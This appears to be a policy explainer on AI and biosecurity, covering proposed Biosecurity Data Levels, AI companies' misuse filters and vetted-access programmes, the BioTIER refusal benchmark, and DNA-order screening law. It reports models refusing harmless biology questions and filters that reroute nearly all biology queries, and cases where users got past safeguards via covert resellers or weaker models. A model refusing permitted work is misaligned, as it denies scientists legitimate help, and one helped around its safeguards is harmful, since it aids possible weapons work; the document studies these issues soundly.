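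Leaving hazardous biology out of a model's training data may still be a considerable obstacle for someone with little expertise. A person who needs a model to explain basic virology may not know how to retrain one, although AI systems that write code are making this easier. The exclusion would hardly slow a well-staffed state programme. Combining it with other safeguards helps, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack.

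An attacker who wants to undo an exclusion needs the missing data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers could release models openly with less risk if that data were hard to get. It is too late to restrict viral sequences that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded, so the paper proposes controlling access to the most dangerous data that scientists produce in the future.

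## Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposal for graded access to new data

In February 2026 law professor Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and their co-authors proposed such controls for new biological data. They would sort the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to how much it could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. Most data would stay open, and access would become stricter at each level. The fullest account is in the paper on securing pathogen data, and a shorter version, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the journal Science.

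The idea followed a 2025 conference marking 50 years since biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. After the conference, more than 100 researchers endorsed a statement on AI and biosecurity. Bloomfield and colleagues write only that these researchers endorsed controls on data, and that the five levels are meant to help design those controls. Some news reports said the researchers had endorsed the levels themselves.

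The proposal's premise is that a biological AI model's capabilities depend closely on its training data, as the results for ESM3 and Evo 2 suggest. Bloomfield told Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons?* that controlling the models instead would be difficult because they are becoming cheap to build and many people can build them. Laboratory data still take money and expertise to produce. Language models can be trained to turn away suspicious users, but Chan and colleagues point out that biological AI models can't identify a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model. At present each developer decides alone which data to leave out. Pannu complained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers have no expert guidance on which data are risky and have to guess.

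### The five levels

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None of the things below; this is almost all biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Registered users, whose downloads the provider logs and limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, persist or escape detection | Users whose identity the provider has also verified |
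| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular project, working in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Users who have also passed advance screening, under the closest monitoring |

The names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems don't correspond, so work in a BSL-3 laboratory doesn't necessarily produce BDL-3 data. The levels also differ from the American list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, which is organized by organism. A single virus could yield data at several levels, since its genetic sequence reveals less than measurements of how it behaves. Bloomfield and Pannu discussed in a Lawfare podcast how difficult it is to sort data by capability. The existing list wouldn't adequately control access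 to data, because it governs who may possess the organisms, and many of their sequences remain in public databases, as Judd (2026) notes in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*.

All four restricted levels concern viruses. Data on bacteria and toxins, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, would fall into BDL-0 because the proposal targets pandemics. It therefore shares the narrow focus that Hersman and Nelson criticised in companies' tests of their models. It also covers only data for training biological AI models, not written accounts of how to produce a weapon, so governments would still need classification to protect the old production reports even if Congress adopted every level.

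### Bringing the code to the data

At BDL-1 and BDL-2, scientists could still download the data, but the provider would know who had them. An audit log would record who opened or changed a dataset, when and how, with a digital signature that exposes tampering. Without reading anyone's research, software could look for odd behaviour, such as a researcher downloading far more than usual in the week before leaving a job. Providers could also plant decoy records that no legitimate project would need, and hide a watermark in each copy so that officials could trace a leak.

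Of these tools, logs and hardware security keys are already familiar in computing, but watermarks are hard to preserve once people edit the data. Identifying users by how they type would require months of typing records for each person. Bloomfield and colleagues would also like hardware that hides the raw data even from the people analysing it, but concede that this "may be very difficult or impossible".

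The main safeguard for BDL-3 and BDL-4 data is a secure research environment ("trusted research environment" is the proposal's term). Scientists normally copy a dataset and analyse it on their own computers. Here, the data stay on isolated computers, approved scientists send in their code, and a reviewer checks the results before anything leaves the environment.

Medical researchers already work this way. OpenSAFELY in England lets them study patient records without taking copies, and an American system did the same for COVID records. Judd describes All of Us, an NIH research programme with more than 750,000 participants. Anyone who accepts the terms online can see its summary data. To work with individual records, a researcher needs a verified institution, ethics training and a signed agreement, and must analyse them on the programme's own system.

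These examples show that scientists will tolerate the arrangement, but checking results is harder in biology. A reviewer of medical results mostly has to make sure that nobody can identify a patient, and averages over large groups are usually safe. A reviewer of virus research would have to recognise a dangerous finding, which might fit in one line of a table. A trained model is even harder to check, because its parameters may contain much of what it learned from the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid users to export the parameters of models trained on the most hazardous data. They acknowledge that the existing environments haven't had to handle large-scale AI training.

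### Who would assign the levels

The proposal calls for Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. It argues that because NIH funds much of the research in question, it can't be objective enough about the risks. The Board's rules would name the virus families, the characteristics studied and the quantity of data, so that different committees would reach the same answer. The rules would cover companies and private laboratories as well as anyone with a federal grant.

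The scientist leading a project would assign a level before collecting any data, ideally using a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The proposal requires deadlines and appeals because of how NIH has handled genetic privacy. NIH committees can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals that are hard or impossible to challenge.

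The draft levels don't yet meet the authors' standard of clarity. The authors criticise earlier oversight policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but use the same phrase to define BDL-1 to BDL-4. They say the Board would have to turn these definitions into objective rules. A rule about, for example, one virus family and 10,000 measurements is easy to apply, but may miss a smaller dataset that teaches a model more.

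During a significant outbreak, policymakers would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible. By then the virus is already spreading, and many laboratories need to work on vaccines, tests and treatments at once, so sharing the data becomes much more useful.

### An invented example

Suppose a university group is developing a vaccine against a family of respiratory viruses. Another laboratory plans to measure how well antibodies work as these viruses change, and the group wants to train a model on the results to predict how long its vaccine will last. The request might go as follows:

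1. Before the measurements begin, the head of the laboratory enters the plan into the Board's tool, which suggests BDL-3. A regional committee has 30 days to object and doesn't. The results go straight into a secure research environment.
2. The vaccine group applies to use them. The provider verifies each member's identity, the university signs an agreement, and a reviewer approves this project only.
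3. The group tests its code on made-up data at home, then sends it in and trains the model inside. The environment logs every run.
4. The group asks to take out a summary of the model's accuracy, a ranking of its five vaccine candidates, and the model itself. The reviewer releases the summary and the ranking. The model stays, because someone else could use it to look for changes that defeat a vaccine.
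5. A manufacturer abroad wants to try the model on a sixth candidate. It must submit its own application or ask the university group to run the test.
6. A year later one of the viruses causes a serious outbreak. The government lifts the restrictions on that virus, and both the group and the manufacturer download the data.

The group loses little if the reviewers are quick, but it could lose most of a year if they take as long as some NIH privacy committees, and the manufacturer would have to wait again for each new idea. Tiered access to the model would help. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes such a system for NTI. The provider could let the manufacturer query the model over a network without handing over its parameters. But a vetted user could also ask harmful questions, so the provider would need to monitor use.

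### Do models need the restricted data?

Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous abilities depend on functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does, and that genetic sequences are less useful alone. Living cells and bodies are so complicated that a model can't easily predict from a sequence how a virus will spread or how ill it will make people. But the authors acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive. If models can learn enough from large amounts of sequence data, they write, the levels will need revision. They call their examples preliminary and ask for experiments that train models with and without particular kinds of data.

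This doubt is more serious because so many sequences are public. The proposal leaves existing data alone, and Jaime Yassif of NTI agrees with this. Yassif argues that trying to remove public data is likely to be futile and could harm the health systems that rely on them, and that most of the data future models will need don't exist yet. This is a good reply if future models need new measurements, but if better models can do without them, attackers already have the data they need and the strictest levels protect very little.

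The evidence is mixed on how much models learn from viral sequences. Even with viruses in its training data, ESM3 predicted the effects of viral mutations rather poorly, which suggests that sequences alone leave out much of the information needed. But Maiwald and colleagues found that excluding viral sequences reduced the performance of larger models more, so larger models apparently learn more from them. This also makes BDL-1 look like the weakest part of the scheme, because it would put new viral sequences behind a login while millions of similar ones remained open, and a model could learn general patterns from the old ones.

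*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), reports that companies are also using AI to generate artificial data where real data are scarce. It recommends that any federal system cover artificial data too. Otherwise, a user who had trained a model on restricted measurements could use it to generate imitations and publish them.

Graded access also faces the old problem of compilation. Judd warns that someone who combines low-risk records may be able to reconstruct characteristics of a pathogen that no single database reveals. The Board could consider quantity when it assigned a level, which American officials can't do when they classify a collection of unclassified items. Considering quantity makes more sense for AI than for the missile silos in Quist's example, since a model may learn nothing from ten measurements and a great deal from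 100,000. But people could get around any threshold by splitting a large dataset into several small ones, so the Board would have to consider what users could combine from different sources. Judd adds that gathering sensitive data in one system gives thieves a single target, and prefers to let agencies keep their own data and connect them through a shared access system.

### Open science, outbreaks and foreign laboratories

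Universities reward academics for openness. A University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees wrote in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that it took years to get such committees to value open-source software, and that most still wouldn't count a restricted release as a comparable achievement. The academic likes the proposals but doubts that university laboratories will adopt them while also having to pay for hosting and maintenance. Bloomfield and colleagues address part of this by asking Congress to fund a shared environment, with usage fees towards its running costs, but the money wouldn't change what promotion committees reward.

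Researchers have also successfully opposed limits on access before. Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, only through a website. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recount that after heavy criticism the company released the code and gave the parameters to eligible non-commercial researchers who asked for them. But proper rules could reduce some of the existing burden. Judd says that a scientist who studies microbial diversity may have to apply separately to ten or more databases, and that a single credential check would save time even for people who never use restricted data.

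*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a second post by the same University of Virginia author, considers how the exception for outbreaks would have worked in January 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how it entered human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates, all before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this work might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and perhaps before the panel had ever met.

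The strongest practical objection to the scheme is that it could delay access to data in a pandemic, but the government could address much of this problem with an automatic rule. It could, for example, lift the restrictions as soon as health authorities reported sustained spread of a new virus between people, and leave the panel to decide whether to restore them for later data. The rule would sometimes release data for an outbreak that soon ended, and nobody could recall those data, but delay in a real pandemic would probably do more harm.

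Access for foreign scientists is harder to settle. Bloomfield and colleagues say the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because otherwise the work and data will move to countries without them. Some American policy is instead moving toward restricting foreign access. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that supports such measures, reports that NIH has already cut off China's access to some databases. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want federal reviews of foreign access to high-risk data and an assessment of whether some training data need export controls. In June 2026 members of both houses of Congress introduced legislation to designate biological data a strategic national resource.

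Most governments want to keep data from terrorists, but keeping it from China to preserve a commercial or military lead is an American goal. A system that pursued both would give other governments less reason to join. Poorer countries also have reason to be suspicious, because they might supply virus samples and then have to apply to an American committee to use the results. WHO experts had a similar concern during the H5N1 dispute.

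### A tiered release already in use

Microsoft researchers and colleagues have already published a study in this way. They reported in Science in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that some escaped the software DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. Before publishing, they worked confidentially with manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve the software, and waited until the improvements were widely in use. Computer security researchers handle newly found flaws the same way.

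They still had to decide what to do with the data and code. Some of the people they consulted wanted everything published so that others could repeat and extend the work, while some wanted restraint. They settled on a tiered release, which Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes. Their article is public. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive material and sorts it into tiers, from low-risk summaries through technical data to the most sensitive software.

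A scientist who wants more than the article provides tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to pass it on. IBBIS can open material to everyone once the danger has passed. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to keep the service running, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS has to close. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for handling an information hazard.

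The system is still a form of secrecy, although Microsoft contrasts it with "relying on secrecy". The public can't see the most sensitive material and approved users may not discuss it, but more people can apply for access. The precedent covers only one paper, whose authors wanted the restrictions. An expert committee can consider a modest number of requests individually, but it couldn't do that for every new virus dataset in the world. Microsoft's account doesn't include the number of applicants or refusals.

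### Compared with classification and the search of 2012

Access to classified information depends mainly on security clearance, which excludes most foreign scientists. Under IBBIS and the proposed data levels, access depends on who the applicants are and why they want the material, so a virologist in another country could in principle qualify. But IBBIS relies on signed agreements. A user who broke one would probably be sued and lose access, whereas someone who leaks classified information can go to prison.

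Unlike Executive Order 13526, the data levels would also cover private work, as the nuclear law on Restricted Data does. A company required to restrict access to its own results might challenge the rules under the First Amendment. The government would have a better case than it would for making biology "born secret", because the rules would cover a narrow range of datasets, vetted scientists could still use the data, and a researcher who objected could appeal.

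A secure research environment would have given the government's advisory board much of what it lacked when it tried to share the H5N1 details selectively. The decision about access would also have come earlier, before the laboratories collected their data. But restricting access couldn't have hidden that the experiment had worked.

IBBIS avoided the legal obstacles of 2012 largely because it is a private organisation holding material that authors gave it voluntarily. The Freedom of Information Act can't be used to demand files from a private charity, and Directive 189 restrains government agencies, not authors. A federal system of data levels would face both obstacles again. In the statute that set up the Board, Congress could exempt the restricted data from disclosure and supply the legal authority that the directive requires. It could also specify when a foreign user needs an export licence.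 If Congress doesn't act, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH make the first rules itself. That would be quicker, but without a new statute NIH would have trouble restricting unclassified results, as it did in 2012.

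## Refusals, monitoring and vetted access at AI companies

Biosecurity Data Levels are still a proposal, but AI companies already decide which biological questions their models will answer, and for whom. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on eight months of abuse of its Claude models, describes five cases of scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic knows of no earlier disclosure of this kind by a private company.

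### Five cases from Anthropic's records

In May 2026 a misuse filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project that would have made a virus more harmful. Such work can lead to better vaccines, and the applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do it at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated even though the filter had blocked every exchange about the application. It traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and shared its findings with government authorities and the affected AI companies. The operator returned within days. The service later used more permissive models for questions that Claude would have refused, and the scientists continued their project,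 with Claude helping to edit the results.

Another researcher outside the United States spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on a virus that might cause a pandemic. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest. The company thinks the help these models gave was limited and mostly clerical.

The filters did not stop the work in the other three cases. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the findings could also help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on toxins in state-supported programmes, largely for medical purposes. One of them asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports. Anthropic had built its filter to keep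 novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the filter let most of this research through. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries, which did not require it to decide what their research was for.

None of this shows what the scientists wanted. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries partly to protect them. A researcher might describe an agent vaguely to hide a weapons programme, or to protect unpublished work. But according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The published evidence doesn't establish that. Covert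 access and a link to a military institute are consistent with a weapons programme, but also with ordinary scientists who want a good model they can't legally buy.

Anthropic compares the difficulty of determining a project's purpose to the case of Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of Soviet researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If users may not know what a project is for, nobody can determine its purpose by reading their conversations.

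Anthropic also selected the five cases. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check how it judged the rest. Anthropic sells vetted access, so it has a commercial interest in the report's conclusion that such access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

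### How the layers work

Companies start by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, using examples of requests and suitable replies. Users sometimes find wording, known as a jailbreak, that makes a model ignore this training, so companies add misuse filters. These are usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers independently of the main model.

Each question may pass a filter on its own, so companies also monitor accounts over time. They can check where a user connects from, which institution the work is for and whether the account resembles others they have banned. In 2025 Anthropic was removing users who persistently tried to jailbreak Claude, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks that would disable all of a model's safeguards at once. Outsiders had found one by then, and Anthropic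 fixed it and paid its discoverer $25,000.

The strength of these layers depends on what a company thinks the model could do. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4, which it called a precaution. It said the protections restricted only a narrow set of tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI applied its corresponding level, "High", to ChatGPT agent in 2025, also as a precaution. According to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its critical level but took precautions anyway because the model had reached an earlier alert threshold.

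Anthropic has since widened its safeguards. Its 2025 tests clearly showed that its models then could not give a sophisticated scientist meaningful help with dangerous research, so the filters dealt mostly with novices and known weapons. By 2026 the company could no longer rule out such help, and it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the filter flags a question, the question is "blocked" in the sense that Opus 5, a less capable model, answers it instead. Anthropic deliberately made the filter broad enough to catch many questions that were very probably harmless. The alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while the company refined the filter. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts and retrained it on new examples. In the company's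 tests, this reduced switches to Opus 5 on biology questions by about 85 percent.

It's hard to tell from that figure how accurate the filter has become, because Anthropic did not publish the starting rate or the share of dangerous questions that the new filter misses. A fall from flagging 20 percent of harmless questions to 3 percent would be an 85 percent reduction, and so would a fall from 2 percent to 0.3 percent. Switching models also limits the quality of the help without necessarily withholding it. Opus 5 is the model that drafted a complete grant application in an hour.

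### Models that refuse too little and too much

BioTIER, published in July 2026, measures both kinds of error. Marshall and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, asked 15 specialists with doctorates to write 542 questions in three sets:

- **Catastrophe avoidance** (249 questions) covers a very small range of knowledge that could contribute to a mass-casualty event. The researchers want developers to exclude it from training data and models to refuse it to practically everyone.
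- **Biomedical dual-use research** (149 questions) covers work that verified scientists should be able to discuss but the general public should not.
- **Related biology** (144 questions) is harmless, and models should always answer it. Many of these questions deal with alarming subjects at a general level, to find out whether a model can tell a topic from a threat.

Each of 52 models from ten developers received every question ten times. Three other AI models then judged whether each reply contained the substance of what the user had asked for.

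Models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 percent of the questions in the first two sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate, but it answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98 percent. Most of the harmless questions it refused were close to the boundary, so it wasn't refusing biology questions in general. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

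Strictness also varied within companies. The two weaker Claude models used by the researcher planning virus experiments refused 28.1 and 41.1 percent of the questions they should have refused. This supports Anthropic's account of why the work ended up on those models, but it also means that the company's protection in that case depended on their being too weak to help much.

A model can become stricter without becoming less useful. Between May and July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its refusal rate on the first two sets from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. Over the same period, the refusal rates of two other leading models fell by 12 and 15 percentage points. A company can tighten or loosen its safeguards without changing the model's name, and a user or regulator who relied on the May figures would have been wrong by July.

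The benchmark also shows that one company's caution achieves little by itself. Only ten of the 398 questions in the first two sets were refused by every model, and the most permissive model answered 379. Nearly all the models, including the strictest, answered one group of high-risk questions, which suggests that developers overlook some of the same risks.

These refusal rates don't measure danger. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and a permissive model that gives wrong answers may help nobody. They asked single questions in English and did not attempt jailbreaks, so a high score doesn't show that a model would resist a determined user. The scoring also counts a refusal as correct for all 149 dual-use questions, although the researchers want verified scientists to get answers to them, so a virologist would consider some of those refusals mistakes.

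### False alarms when misuse is rare

Even an accurate filter inconveniences many people. Suppose that 100,000 honest scientists and ten people planning an attack each ask a model 100 biology questions in a month, and that the filter catches 95 percent of dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of harmless ones.

1. The attackers each ask several dangerous questions, so the filter almost certainly catches all ten of them at least once.
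2. An honest scientist has a 99.5 percent chance of getting any one question through. The chance of getting all 100 through is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 61 percent.
3. The filter therefore blocks about 39,400 honest scientists at least once during the month.
4. Of all the people it blocks, about one in 3,900 is an attacker.

If the company cut false alarms by 85 percent, the filter would still block about 7,200 honest scientists, or 720 for every attacker. A company can't ban everyone whose question sets off the filter. Suppose instead that it reviews the history of each blocked account in the original example, and the review clears 99 percent of the honest users and none of the attackers. That leaves 394 honest users and ten attackers, few enough for staff to investigate one by one. Account monitoring thus makes the filter's warnings usable, but the scientists it clears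 still haven't had their questions answered.

Real filters spread false alarms less evenly than the example does. An ecologist might never set one off, while a virologist might do so every day, because vaccine research and weapons research share some vocabulary. The people most affected are therefore often those working on defences.

Few scientists seem to have published detailed accounts of work that a filter stopped, so it is uncertain how much research filters have hindered. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development, since questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. OpenAI's *Life Science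 Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

### Vetted access for life scientists

The companies respond by lowering the safeguards for people they have checked. OpenAI's special access programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with it. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and intended work. Its models give accepted institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still refuse to help turn an agent into a weapon, and OpenAI continues to watch for abuse.

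A second OpenAI programme invites organisations to apply through a public form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and describe a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The approved uses are broad, from vaccine development and public health to supervised teaching. In return, the organisation accepts a good deal of responsibility for its own staff:

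- It must have ways to report misconduct, controls against insiders who might abuse their access, and a named person who oversees use.
- It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse.
- It must cover OpenAI's liability to others if someone breaks the terms.
- OpenAI may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund.

The form covers OpenAI's mainline models, but organisations that want its most capable models for biology must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness.

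Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Vetted organisations can also use Mythos 5.2, the company's most capable model for life sciences research according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

These programmes suit a large university or drug company, which already has a compliance office. A start-up with four employees may have nobody to put in charge of insider threats. A student or an independent researcher can't apply to OpenAI as an organisation, and a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve can't legitimately use Claude at all. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists around the world, but a subscription alone does not lower the biological safeguards.

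It is also hard to vet the users who worry Anthropic most. At least some of the scientists in its five cases worked in credible institutions with state funding and a plausible medical purpose, so they might have passed a credential check. They raised concern because of the state they worked for and how they had obtained access. Whoever runs a programme that relies on institutions must therefore decide which governments to trust, which no biology test can settle. Marshall and colleagues list further problems, such as approved users sharing their passwords and the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity. If each approval is limited to a particular project, as it would be under the data levels at BDL-3, the company can compare a user's questions with that project.

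### Who should decide

One argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that they can see how people use the models in a way that governments can't. Anthropic points out that scientists sometimes tell Claude secrets that would be useful to defenders. Companies can also change their rules quickly, as Anthropic did with its biology filter. If the company doesn't refuse a dangerous request, probably nobody will, because officials can't classify the answer.

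Critics object that this gives a few private firms a power that democratic governments exercise only under rules. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that companies make these high-stakes decisions "largely on their own", and that the result is an uneven mix of corporate discretion, broad restrictions and open releases. Unlike the rules on classification, OpenAI's terms for biology researchers do not promise reasons for a decision or a chance to appeal it.

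The companies also have their own interests in biology. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations developing medicines, as well as the company's own drug discovery projects. In August, eleven days after Anthropic said that Fable 5 was unsuitable for professional biologists, its *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported that Claude had designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets. One of the two models used, Opus 4.8, was on general sale, so outsiders could still do some work of this kind. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used its safeguards against a competitor, but a drug company whose application it rejected would have no good way to find out whether that was the reason.

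A scientist whom a model refuses can still read the papers, ask a colleague or try another model, so the objection that AI companies now decide who may know what is exaggerated. For ordinary questions about published biology, a refusal causes delay and inconvenience. The objection becomes much stronger as models begin to provide experts with information that is not in print, because the company then controls the only source.

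Government control can be arbitrary too. After Anthropic released Fable to the public, officials feared that users could bypass its safeguards against cyberattacks. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. Biologists abroad who had been using the model lost access because of a danger unrelated to their work.

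SecureBio wants a national standard under which companies would not give advanced biological abilities to unverified users by default, along with tests by independent evaluators. SecureBio makes BioTIER and would probably gain business from this, but the proposal would at least make the rules consistent and public. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. Companies could keep running the filters, which they have to adjust constantly, while an outside body sets the criteria for vetted access and hears appeals from scientists whom a company has turned away.

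Such a standard would have the least effect on open-weight models, since nobody vets the people who download them. Even the strictest open-weight model in the BioTIER tests refused only 47.1 percent of the questions it should have refused.

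## Screening of DNA orders and laws on AI models

Nobody vets the people who download an open-weight model, but the model can only give them information. *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that AI-enabled biological designs are digital predictions and do no physical harm by themselves. To turn a sequence into a molecule, a laboratory usually orders the DNA from a manufacturer. If the manufacturer checks the order, the check applies regardless of which model the customer used or what the customer has read.

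### How suppliers check an order

DNA and its relative RNA are nucleic acids, and suppliers make them to the sequence a customer sends. Screening means checking both the sequence and the customer. In outline:

1. Software compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA that experts link to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. The supplier verifies who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the order.
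3. If the software flags the sequence, the supplier asks for more information, such as proof that the customer may legally possess it.
4. The supplier fills or refuses the order, keeps a record, and reports concerns it can't resolve.

Some laboratories own benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA on site. In guidance summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the US health department therefore also asks the makers of these machines to check sequences and customers.

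Suppliers began screening voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) traces the practice to episodes such as a 2006 purchase of a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not properly vetted the buyer. That year the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the government focus on the point where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. Suppliers then agreed on common procedures through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and the health department issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010. An international technical standard followed in 2024, but no country has to adopt it (*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*).

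### What the law requires in December 2026

In the United States, the screening requirement depends on federal funding. On 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline, the White House issued a national screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

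It replaces a 2024 framework that had already made funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen orders (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Under that framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers by simulating an adversary's behaviour. Reports of flagged orders will go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

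Researchers who violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The requirement does not cover purchases made with private money, although the policy encourages suppliers to screen every order. A future administration could revise the policy without congressional approval.

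The United Kingdom relies on guidance that the government published in October 2024. The guidance has no legal force but recommends much the same checks. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that, under this guidance, customers should say when an order contains a sequence of concern and explain why they need it. Suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask regular customers to update their details every 18 months.

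The European Union has no common screening requirement yet. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a few countries, including France, have extended their own laws on dangerous microbes to synthetic DNA. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business making or selling synthetic nucleic acids in the EU to screen orders. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their annual worldwide revenue. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have an equal say on the proposal, according to the Parliament's publication *European Biotech Act*, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. The EESC (2026), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, also wants to require customers to have a license to receive products of concern, much as governments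 control the chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

American rules may influence suppliers elsewhere, because American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a law covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, since foreign companies would have to screen orders to sell there. Some already screen voluntarily, including BGI, one of China's largest suppliers.

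### Bills to make screening mandatory

U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. It would cover anyone who sells synthetic nucleic acids or the equipment for making them to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules on checking sequences and customers, and would have to review them at least every two years. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem, after which a court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company.

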